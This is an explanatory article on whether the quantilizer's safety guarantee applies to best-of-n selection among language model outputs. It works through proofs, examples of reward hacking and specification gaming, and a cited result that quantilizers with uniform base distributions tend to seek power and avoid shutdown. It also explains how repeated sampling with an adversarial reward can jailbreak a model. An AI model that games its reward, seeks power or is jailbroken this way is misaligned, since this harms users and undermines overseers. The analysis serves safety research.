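# Does the quantilizer safety guarantee hold when selecting among language model samples?

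## What quantilizers and best-of-n selection are, and why they are compared

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that chooses at random among high-scoring actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. It starts from a set of actions that its designers already trust, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth or hundredth. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the idea in 2015 and 2016. Taylor also proved that picking from the top tenth causes, on average, at most ten times the harm of picking without ranking.

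Best-of-n sampling aims to get better answers from a language model by drawing n answers to the same prompt, scoring them, and returning the one with the highest score. Keeping the best of ten resembles picking from the top tenth, as a quantilizer does, so the same limit on harm might seem to apply. If it did, one of the most common ways of using a language model would come with a safety guarantee without anyone having to build one in.

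### Imperfect scores and Taylor's remedy

Designers can seldom specify everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy score, an imperfect measure of quality that it uses to rank its options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collected examples of what can happen when a system maximizes that score. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept driving in a small circle, hitting the same boost each time, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. The score matches the designer's wishes fairly well for ordinary behavior, but not for the extreme behavior that a maximizer selects.

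Nothing was at stake in these failures. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's paper, gives a more serious example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Profit is the proxy score, and the damage from a crash is part of the cost, a non-negative number for the harm an action does that the proxy score does not count.

Taylor's remedy, the quantilizer, uses a fraction q and a base distribution, which is the distribution candidates come from before any selection. It ranks everything in the base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. The fraction q sets how hard the system optimizes. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it turns into a maximizer.

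Suppose that human traders would choose a market-crashing plan one time in a million, and that this plan also happens to make the most money. A maximizer picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in 100,000, and one with q = 0.01 picks it one time in 10,000. The designers only need to start from a distribution in which the plan is rare, even if they don't know that it is dangerous or that it exists. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad apples.

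Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one of the control tasks, a car has to reach a finish line, and the proxy score was how far it moved to the right. The maximizing agent drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the maximizing agents in all three settings. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, they did substantially better in one setting (at q = 0.01) and somewhat worse in the other two.

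Those were toy problems, and quantilizers have mostly not been implemented. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. One obstacle, which *Embedded Agency* raises, is that it's unclear where a trusted distribution would come from.

### What a language model supplies

A language model defines a probability distribution over sequences of words, which it learns by predicting the next word across a great deal of text (Vassar College, *Large Language Models Part 1*, 2025). Given a prompt, which is a piece of text to continue, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

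This procedure is called sampling, and two runs on the same prompt will usually give different answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings (such as the "temperature", which controls how strongly the program favors likely words) therefore determine a probability distribution over complete answers. This is the base distribution for a language model. There are far too many possible answers to list them all with their probabilities, but anyone with access to the model can draw samples from the distribution.

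The distribution depends on how far the model has been trained. A pretrained model has completed only the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word in a text. Given a question, it may continue with a good answer, a bad answer like those on careless web pages, or more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, decline some requests and do better at particular kinds of task. This produces a post-trained model, the kind used in nearly every public chatbot. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of an international scientific assessment, reports that developers increasingly get their improvements from this later stage.

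The distinction matters because "the model's outputs" can mean samples from either a pretrained or a post-trained model. Someone who trusts a pretrained model as a base distribution is trusting the text it learned to imitate. If the model is post-trained, they must also trust the further training, which deliberately moved the distribution away from that text.

### Best-of-n, step by step

Best-of-n needs one more part, a way to score answers. Usually this is a reward model. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, define it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for preferable responses to that prompt. It may reflect human preferences, which developers typically capture by training a second neural network on people's comparisons between answers, or it may measure correctness in mathematics or code. The procedure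 is then short:

1. Draw n answers independently from the language model, all for the same prompt.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked sink, and n is 4. The scores below are invented. The cost column shows whether the answer would hurt someone, and the program has no access to it.

| Answer | Proxy score | Cost |
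|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 0.61 | 0 |
| Call a plumber | 0.35 | 0 |
| A long, confident guide: pour in bleach, then vinegar | 0.88 | 1 |
| Put a bucket underneath and unscrew the trap | 0.74 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns the third answer, which is harmful because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. The reward model scores it highest because its training favored thorough, confident guides and didn't cover the gas. Picking one of the four answers at random would return the harmful one a quarter of the time, while selecting by score always returns it, a fourfold increase. If the reward model had instead given that answer the lowest score, selection would have removed the danger, so selection can reduce harm as well as increase it. The concern is with cases where harmful answers score highly.

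Best-of-n selection is widely used. Jacobson and colleagues cite deployed applications that run it while serving many users at once, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) ranks it as the most prominent way to steer a model toward human preferences during use, without retraining. When answers can be checked directly, as when a program must pass a set of tests, the selector can rank them by what people actually care about. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the vast majority of real-world settings offer no such check, and that a learned reward model has become the standard substitute. They also note that when n is large, the procedure starts to pick answers that score well but are poor. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

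Developers also use reward models to train language models, which changes the models themselves. Best-of-n, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, applies the reward model only at test time, to choose among finished outputs. The base distribution does not change, so every answer a user receives is one the model could have produced without the reward model. This is a large part of why people compare best-of-n to a quantilizer.

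### The argument for transfer

Both procedures sample from a base distribution in a way that favors items with high proxy scores. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, while best-of-n draws n items at random and takes the one that scores highest. Lowering q or raising n makes the selection harder and raises the typical score. The two procedures do not give identical results, however. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth of the base distribution, but the best of ten draws comes from that tenth only about 65 percent of the time.

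*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) explicitly combines quantilizers with best-of-n selection. Taylor's design needs a base distribution that people can sample many times without getting a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down. Jermyn suggested filling this gap by training a generative model (one that produces new examples resembling its training data, as a language model does) on human-written text, then prompting it for the work of a good person. The prompt describes the model as a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and introduces a description of how this person intends to do it. The model's output is then a sample from something like the distribution of plans that good people would make. To quantilize, Jermyn proposed drawing 1/q such samples and returning the top one, which is best-of-n with n = 1/q. Jermyn ended up doubting that the scheme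 offers much, on grounds of both power and safety.

Spelled out, the case for thinking that best-of-n inherits the quantilizer's guarantee has four premises:

1. Selection makes no output more than n times likelier than it was under the base distribution.
2. A single sample from the base distribution has a very low expected cost.
3. Harm can be treated as a non-negative cost, with no offsetting unscored benefits that selection might remove.
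4. Harm depends on the single output that selection returns.

The conclusion is that the expected harm of the selected output stays low, at no more than n times the figure in premise 2.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows by multiplication. When harm is yes or no, the expected cost of one sample is the base harm rate, the probability that a single unselected sample is harmful. If the base harm rate is one in a million and n is 16, the probability that the selected sample is harmful is at most 16 in a million. If the base harm rate is one in fifty, the limit rises to 32 percent, even though premise 1 still holds. A proof can establish how far selection can multiply harm for every model, but the base harm rate is an empirical fact about a particular model, prompt and kind of harm.

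The third premise is easy to overlook. Suppose a model's ordinary answers about drains often include a warning never to mix cleaning products, but the reward model gives no credit for the warning and scores shorter answers higher. Selection then removes warnings that were preventing some accidents. A limit on only the harm that answers cause would not cover the loss of this protection. On the fourth premise, a single answer about a sink does its good or harm by itself, but a system that writes software makes thousands of choices in a row, and edits that are each harmless can together open a security hole.

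Premises 2 to 4 would need defending even if best-of-n were exactly a quantilizer, because Taylor's own design also depends on them. MIRI warned in its announcement that the approach depends strongly on how the base distribution is specified. It added that Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

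## The quantilizer guarantee and its assumptions

Taylor's guarantee holds because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected cost can therefore rise by at most the same factor, whatever the cost turns out to be. The proof takes two lines, but its assumptions need more attention because the guarantee can hold exactly and still provide very little protection.

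### Definition and proof

Let D(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. For a language model, an action is a complete answer. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy score and, starting from the highest, gives each one a probability of D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last action to receive any probability usually gets less than D(a)/q, because only part of its base probability fits inside the top fraction q. If several actions tie for that place, they split the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. All lower-scoring actions get zero probability.

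Here is the calculation for four actions with invented scores and q = 0.1:

| Action | Proxy score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| X | 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Action W fits entirely inside the top tenth, so it becomes ten times as likely. Only 0.06 of X's 0.10 base probability fits, so X becomes six times as likely. The average score rises from 3.86 under the base distribution to 7.8 under the quantilizer.

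The proof of the guarantee, which Carey also sets out, is as follows:

1. By the definition above, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiply both sides by the cost c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions. The left side is now the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

The proof needs costs to be non-negative because a negative cost would reverse the inequality for that action. It assumes nothing else about costs. The second step does not use the proxy score, so the limit holds however bad the score is.

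Suppose the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 0.01 with q = 0.1, and at most 1 with q = 0.001. Whether a bound of 1 is useful depends on the units of cost. If cost is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, expected cost is the probability of harm, which can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. If cost is damage in millions of dollars, the bound limits average damage to a million dollars, which could be useful to know.

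The guarantee requires the hidden cost of actions to have a finite average under the base distribution. This is a weaker condition than the one given by a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, who wrote that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit. But an average of 0.001 could come from a cost of 1 that occurs once in a thousand samples, or from a cost of a million that occurs once in a billion, and the guarantee is the same in both cases. Someone who estimated the average from ten thousand samples would very probably notice the frequent small harm but miss the rare catastrophe.

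### When the top fraction is costly

Harm can actually reach this limit. Suppose that 1 percent of the base distribution is harmful and that these harmful actions get the highest proxy scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes harm 10 percent of the time, and one with q = 0.02 does so half the time. At q = 0.01 or below, every action it can pick is harmful. As q falls from 1 to 0.01, the rate of harm is always exactly 1/q times the base rate, while the designers, who see only the proxy score, see it improve.

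A larger q would have avoided this, but it lets in mediocre actions and loses much of the benefit of selection. The right setting depends on how much of the base distribution is harmful and where the harmful actions rank. The designers don't know either, because if they did, they could include that information in the score. In one task, results might get much worse once q falls below 0.3, while in another, q could go down to 0.05 without trouble.

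In some tasks no useful q exists. For example, a company might score debt-collection letters by how much money they bring in, when only illegal threats bring in a lot. Every high-scoring letter is then harmful, and the company can avoid threats only by selecting so weakly that the score hardly affects which letter it sends. Quantilizing can't fix this because the problem is the score itself.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) found the same limit in a different setting. Their agent moves between states of an environment, and in some states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning that it differs from the true reward. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. If there could be as many corrupt states as there are states above the threshold, every state it picks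 from might be corrupt, and the bound guarantees nothing. Under their assumptions, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt, or 0.9 if one state in a hundred is corrupt. A higher threshold would raise the observed reward but leave too few good states to dilute the corrupt ones.

### Why the ratio matters and why the choice is random

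A strategy can offer the same protection only if it limits the probability ratio. Suppose a strategy makes some action eleven times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the cost function is 1 for that action and 0 for everything else. The strategy's expected cost is then eleven times that of the base distribution, which exceeds a tenfold limit. A strategy that stays within the limit for every non-negative cost function must therefore keep every ratio at ten or below. This converse of the theorem depends on requiring the limit to hold for every non-negative cost function. Designers who knew something about where the harm lies could allow higher ratios elsewhere.

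Among strategies that keep the ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. This limit caps the probability of each action a at D(a)/q. Moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one that is still below its cap always raises the expected score. When no such move remains, the top actions are at their caps and the strategy is the quantilizer. In the four-action example, no strategy that keeps ratios at ten or below can average more than 7.8.

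*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a justification from adversarial assumptions. An imagined opponent picks the least convenient cost function possible, as long as it assigns little expected cost to the average action. The assumption is a way to represent ignorance about the cost function, and doesn't require believing that such an opponent exists. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* says the assumption is appropriate when it's easy to specify a policy known to be safe, but hard to say anything about the cost except that it is non-negative.

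A plain maximizer does very badly against this opponent. It always returns the top-scoring action, so the probability ratio for that action is 1/D(a). This is 25 for action W, but it is far larger for text. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in 10^60. The opponent can assign all of the harm to that answer. The base distribution almost never produces it, so the expected harm under the base distribution stays negligible, while the maximizer causes the harm every time.

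Penalizing improbable actions steers the system away from bizarre answers. The system would maximize the score minus some multiple of −log D(a), which grows as the action becomes less likely. But it would still return one particular answer, and even the most ordinary 200-token answer has a tiny probability. Carey makes this point for a continuum of actions, where each action has probability zero. In that setting, any method that picks a single action to maximize a weighted sum of score and imitation has no lower limit on its performance.

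These methods lack randomness. By contrast, the best strategy under a penalty on how far the whole distribution moves from the base is itself random. Developers use such a penalty, based on KL divergence, when they train language models against reward models. However, KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a limit on it is weaker than a limit on the maximum ratio.

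*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the* asks why quantilizers keep the top of the ranking, where the most extreme actions are, instead of sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles or always taking the action at the 99th. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile has the same problem as maximizing. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles uses only 9 percent of the base distribution instead of 10, so the highest ratio of an action's selection probability to its base probability rises from 10 to about 11. It also excludes the best-scoring actions. Against an opponent who can place the harm on any action, this weakens the safety guarantee and lowers the expected score.

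Cutting off the top actions makes sense only with extra knowledge. One reply in that discussion gives the example of knowing that most of the disastrous actions sit at the 99.99th percentile. Another reply considers a score that is the true value plus random error with a known distribution. One can then calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, without randomizing, but the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the error distribution.

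### Hidden rewards that are not only losses

Carey's "robust reward problem" can be used to test the third premise of the argument for transfer, which rules out unscored benefits. In it, true performance is the sum of the proxy score and a hidden reward, which may be negative. The designers don't know the hidden reward, but they know it lowers the average performance of the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations, by at most k. The rationale for this bound is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must demonstrate it properly.

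Carey compared strategies by their guaranteed performance, which is how well they do under the worst hidden reward that fits these conditions. The winner depends on what hidden rewards are possible:

| Possible hidden rewards | Imitation guarantees | Quantilization guarantees | Maximization guarantees | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only losses, of any size | Base average score − k | Its average score − k/q | Nothing, if single actions have negligible probability | Quantilization, with a suitable q |
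| Losses of at most c, gains of any size | Base average score − k | Its average score − c | Top score − c | Maximization or imitation |
| Losses and gains of any size | Base average score − k | Nothing | Nothing | Imitation |

In Taylor's original setting, where only losses are possible, the best q depends on k, as the earlier example with four actions illustrates. With so few actions, even the maximizer has a finite guarantee, because it is the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.04.

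| q | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.1 | Guarantee if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 3.86 | 3.76 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 5.72 | 5.52 | 4.72 |
| 0.1 | 7.80 | 6.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.04 (maximization) | 9.00 | 6.50 | −3.50 |

If the demonstrations' hidden costs are small, fairly hard selection helps. If those costs are five times as large, q = 0.1 does worse than plain imitation, and only gentle selection does better. So a small q can be a bad choice even though the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available.

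If losses are capped at c and gains are unlimited, quantilizing with q below 1 is never the best choice. The opponent can assign a huge hidden benefit to the actions the quantilizer leaves out and a loss of c to all the others. The benefit keeps the base average acceptable, but the quantilizer never selects the actions that carry it. It loses c whichever action it selects, so taking the top-scoring one would be better. In the example with c = 3 and k = 0.1, the maximizer guarantees 6, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 4.8, and imitation guarantees 3.76. With c = 8, imitation is best, and the quantilizer's guarantee falls to −0.2.

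When harm is either 0 or 1, with no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q or 1, whichever is smaller, where k is the base harm rate. The theorem therefore helps only when q is larger than k. Below that, the quantilizer has no better guarantee than a maximizer.

If losses and gains can both be of any size, every strategy except exactly imitating the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does, and another action less often. The opponent can assign a huge loss to the first action and a gain to the second, sized so that the two cancel in expectation under the base distribution. The strategy then has a large expected loss, because it incurs the loss more often and receives the gain less often.

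These worst-case results don't predict typical performance. The pinball game was the only one of Carey's tests whose hidden reward was never positive, yet it was one of the two where imitation did better.

### Harms and benefits that cancel

Carey also covered the intermediate case in which hidden gains are possible but capped at some amount b. The proof still works if one measures cost as the shortfall from b, the maximum hidden reward. The base distribution then has an expected cost of up to k + b, which the quantilizer can multiply by up to 1/q. Its expected hidden reward is therefore at least −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

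The second term can be large even when the base distribution looks harmless. With k = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee is −9. Nine tenths of ordinary actions might each bring an unscored benefit of 1, while the remaining tenth each do 9 units of harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful tenth has the highest proxy scores, the quantilizer picks from it every time and gets −9.

Taylor worried that ordinary human actions might be like this. Leaving home five minutes late slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which people are born. Perhaps most ordinary actions have enormous consequences, good or bad, that no human can foresee. People can live with this because the good and the bad roughly balance, but a theorem about non-negative costs counts only the harm. If half of all actions eventually do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of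 good, the expected cost of the base distribution is 500. The limit for q = 0.1 is then 5,000, which is five times the harm of the worst available action.

The harm may not occur even when the limit is useless. If the proxy score is unrelated to these distant consequences, the top tenth contains as many good actions as bad ones, and their average effect stays at zero. The average becomes harmful only if the score correlates with harm. That is most plausible for a system that can predict distant effects and whose goal benefits from the bad ones, and much less so for a reward model that scores advice about a blocked sink by its wording. The more immediate danger with such a model is that selection will remove safety warnings that don't raise the score.

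### The base has to be safe already

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the base distribution and does not imply that this distribution is safe. It also covers only a single choice, since a series of choices can multiply the factor. In MIRI's examples, a quantilizer asked to reduce cancer rates might make people die of some other illness first, or hand the task over to a maximizer, which would be an effective way to get a high score. The only protection in both cases is that such actions are rare in the base distribution.

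A uniform distribution over options doesn't provide this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a theorem about quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. When one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, then for most ways of valuing outcomes, the quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. A system can usually reach more outcomes if it gains resources or avoids being shut down. Seeking power is therefore common under a uniform base even before selection, and Taylor's bound holds without preventing it.

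Taylor's paper also proposes "targeted impact", which might loosen the link between power and risk. According to MIRI, the designers would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. The quantilizer could then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. Jermyn could not see how this improves on the ordinary guarantee, because the proposal seemed to end in the same condition and produce the same algorithm.

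Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the whole distribution has to be safe, and one from its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task. The bound guarantees that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes harm at most once in a thousand uses only if the base harm rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

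## Whether best-of-n selection obeys the same bound

Best-of-n obeys a bound like the quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q. It makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it multiplies expected cost by at most n. This is the first of four premises in the argument that the quantilizer guarantee transfers, and the easiest to establish.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that best-of-n returns one of its own candidates:

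1. Costs are never negative, so the returned output costs no more than all n candidates put together.
2. Each candidate is a draw from the base distribution, so the expected total cost of the n candidates is n times the expected cost of one draw.
3. The expected cost of the returned output is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution.

If one draw has an expected cost of 0.001, four draws have a total expected cost of 0.004, so the expected cost of the chosen draw is at most 0.004, however it is chosen. As with the quantilizer, setting the cost to 1 for one output and 0 for all others shows that best-of-n selection makes that output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

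These steps don't depend on how the program chooses. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove the ratio limit for any selection rule, whether it uses the proxy score, a coin toss or full knowledge of which candidates are harmful. Even someone who read all n candidates and deliberately returned the worst one would cause at most n times the base distribution's expected harm. The same limit therefore applies to a reward model that is badly trained or that an attacker has tampered with.

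The same limit applies to modified versions of best-of-n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares several that try to reduce reward hacking. One subtracts a penalty from the score of any candidate that the language model considers improbable, another penalizes candidates that differ from the rest of the batch, and a third adjusts for length. Each rule picks one of the n samples, so its limit is n whether or not it reduces reward hacking.

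A limit of n protects against a hostile selector only while n is small. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can effectively jailbreak a model, getting it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 draws, an attacker who draws 10,000 times and keeps the most harmful answer succeeds about 63 percent of the time.

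The bound holds even if the candidates are correlated, because the expected total of n costs is always the sum of the n expectations. Block and Polyanskiy state their result for independent samples, but their proof uses only each sample's individual distribution. Correlation does affect how close the harm can come to the limit. If all n candidates are copies of one draw, selection has no effect and the ratio stays at 1. If the program draws candidates so that two harmful ones never appear together, a hostile selector can reach exactly n times the base harm rate.

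Each candidate must come from the base distribution, and some common procedures break this condition. For example, a program might show the model its first answer and ask for a different one. If the usual answer is safe, the second answer comes from a distribution without it, where harm could be far more common. The proof also doesn't cover a program that asks the model to merge its five best answers into one, because the merged text is not one of the candidates and the base distribution might almost never produce it.

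### Where the extra probability goes

An output's score quantile u is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than it does. If there are no ties, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is the ratio of the probability of an output at quantile u under best-of-n to its probability under the base distribution.

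| Score quantile | Ratio under best-of-10 | Ratio under a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 4.72 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.14 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

Best-of-10 makes samples that score below about the 77th percentile less likely than under the base model, and samples above it more likely. The ratio of new to original probability reaches its maximum only at the very top, while the quantilizer applies that maximum to the whole top tenth.

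Ties change the formula. A program may draw the same output several times, and the repeats do nothing to raise its chances once one copy is in the batch. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the exact ratio for an output y. Let a be the probability that a random draw scores strictly below y, and b the probability that it scores no higher than y. The ratio is then

b^(n−1) × [1 + (a/b) + (a/b)² + … + (a/b)^(n−1)].

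The bracket has n terms, none larger than 1, so it lies between 1 and n. When y is very improbable, a and b are almost equal, and the bracket is close to n. This returns the formula without ties. The four actions from the quantilizer example show the correction at work, since each of them is likely enough to come up repeatedly in ten draws:

| Action | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability under best-of-10 | Ratio | Quantilizer's ratio (q = 0.1) |
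|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 0.04 | 0.335 | 8.4 | 10 |
| X | 7 | 0.10 | 0.444 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 0.36 | 0.220 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |

Best-of-10 has an average score of 7.22, below the quantilizer's 7.80, which is the highest average any strategy can reach under this ratio limit.

Different outputs can also tie, so a coarse score limits the ratio by itself. Suppose the score is whether a program passes its tests, 30 percent of draws pass, and the selector returns a random passing draw if there is one. Passing programs then become at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely as in a single draw, however large n is.

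### Comparing best-of-10 with the top tenth

Setting q = 1/n gives the two procedures the same maximum ratio, but they differ in other ways. For n = 10 and no ties:

| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Average score quantile | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence from the base | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |

The sample chosen by best-of-n has an average quantile of n/(n+1), so matching the quantilizer's 0.95 takes 19 samples. This raises the maximum ratio to 19, compared with 10 for the quantilizer, so best-of-n is somewhat less efficient by that measure.

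The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is ln n − (n−1)/n. Many papers treated this formula as exact, until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising. The formula is accurate when the selected output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat it, which is usually true of long answers but not short ones. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was too high by the time n reached 20 for a prompt asking for the capital of France.

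*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the result to more realistic reward functions, which can give different outputs the same score. It also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL divergence, which averages over outputs, to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For best-of-n, the bound rises across this family from ln n − (n−1)/n to ln n, which corresponds to a maximum ratio of n.

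### When the harmful outputs score highest

Suppose that harmful outputs have a total base probability of p and all score above the harmless ones. Best-of-n then returns a harmful output whenever the candidates include one. With independent draws, all n are harmless with probability (1−p)^n, so the probability of harm is exactly 1 − (1−p)^n. No selection rule can make harm more likely with independent draws, because it can return a harmful output only if at least one candidate is harmful.

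With a base harm rate of 1 percent, the figures are:

| n | Probability of harm under best-of-n | Probability of harm under a quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% |

Best-of-n is a little safer than the quantilizer here because its batch sometimes contains no harmful candidate. The difference matters only when n·p is large, and neither procedure is acceptable in that case. For a base harm rate of one in a million and n = 16, the exact figure for best-of-n is 15.9999 in a million, and the quantilizer's limit is 16 in a million.

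*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that, on difficult prompts, the chance of accepting a bad answer also rises as the program draws more candidates. To counter this, the paper proposes drawing candidates in small batches and checking their scores against calibrated thresholds along the way.

### Using more samples without loosening the bound

An operator can lower the thousandfold limit that comes with a thousand samples by having the program draw N candidates, keep the k with the highest scores, and return one of those k at random. The average harm from the returned output is then the total harm of the k finalists divided by k, which is at most the total for all N divided by k. The expected harm is therefore at most N/k times that of a single sample.

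| Candidates drawn (N) | Finalists (k) | Maximum ratio | Average score quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.950 |

As N grows with N/k fixed at 10, the procedure approaches a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The extra samples locate the top tenth more accurately without changing the limit on harm. In ordinary best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the limit on harm, so drawing more samples also increases the risk (and, at large n, often lowers true quality).

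The final choice among the k has to be random. If a website draws 30 answers, shows the user the best three and lets them click on one, the limit is 30, not 10, because the user's click is part of the selection rule and may favor the harmful answer every time.

A program can also implement a quantilizer exactly if it can tell which scores belong to the top fraction. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, which draws one answer at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the base distribution reaches the threshold, every qualifying answer becomes 1/w times as likely, and all others have probability zero. This is a quantilizer with q = w, and it takes 1/w draws on average. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, it takes ten draws, the same as best-of-10, but gives a higher average quantile of 0.95.

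The danger comes from using the same score threshold for every prompt. One answer in ten might score at least 0.9 on an easy prompt, but only one in 100,000 on a hard one. If the program keeps drawing on the hard prompt until an answer reaches the threshold, the maximum ratio is 100,000. If it stops after 50 unsuccessful draws and returns nothing, the ratio can't exceed 50.

Beirami and colleagues judge best-of-n superior to rewind-and-repeat because it scores higher at the same KL divergence. At 1.40 nats, rewind-and-repeat accepts the top 24.6 percent of the base distribution and averages a quantile of 0.877, against 0.909 for best-of-10. But its maximum ratio is only 4.1, against 10 for best-of-10. KL divergence is a reasonable measure of how much of the model's ordinary behavior remains, but a limit on rare harm depends on the maximum ratio, and by that measure rewind-and-repeat is better.

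### Why a limit on KL divergence is not enough

A model may be far more dangerous than best-of-8 even if both have the same KL divergence from the base model. Developers often describe a model as staying close to its base because this divergence is small, but a small divergence doesn't establish that the model is as safe as best-of-8.

If the base model causes harm with probability one in a billion, best-of-8 causes harm with probability at most eight in a billion, and its KL divergence from the base model is at most 1.20 nats. A model that produces harmful outputs 7 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model, has about the same KL divergence. Its harmful outputs are 70 million times as likely as the base model's, but the natural logarithm of 70 million is only about 18, and KL divergence multiplies this by their 7 percent probability. The harmful outputs therefore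 contribute 1.26 nats. The harmless outputs are slightly less likely than before, which subtracts 0.07 and leaves a total of about 1.20 nats.

Making the base model safer hardly helps under a KL limit. If the base harm rate falls a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, the bound on the harm rate for best-of-8 also falls a thousandfold. But a model with a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the base can still cause harm about 5 percent of the time. A KL limit therefore provides almost none of the protection that a quantilizer gets from the rarity of catastrophes.

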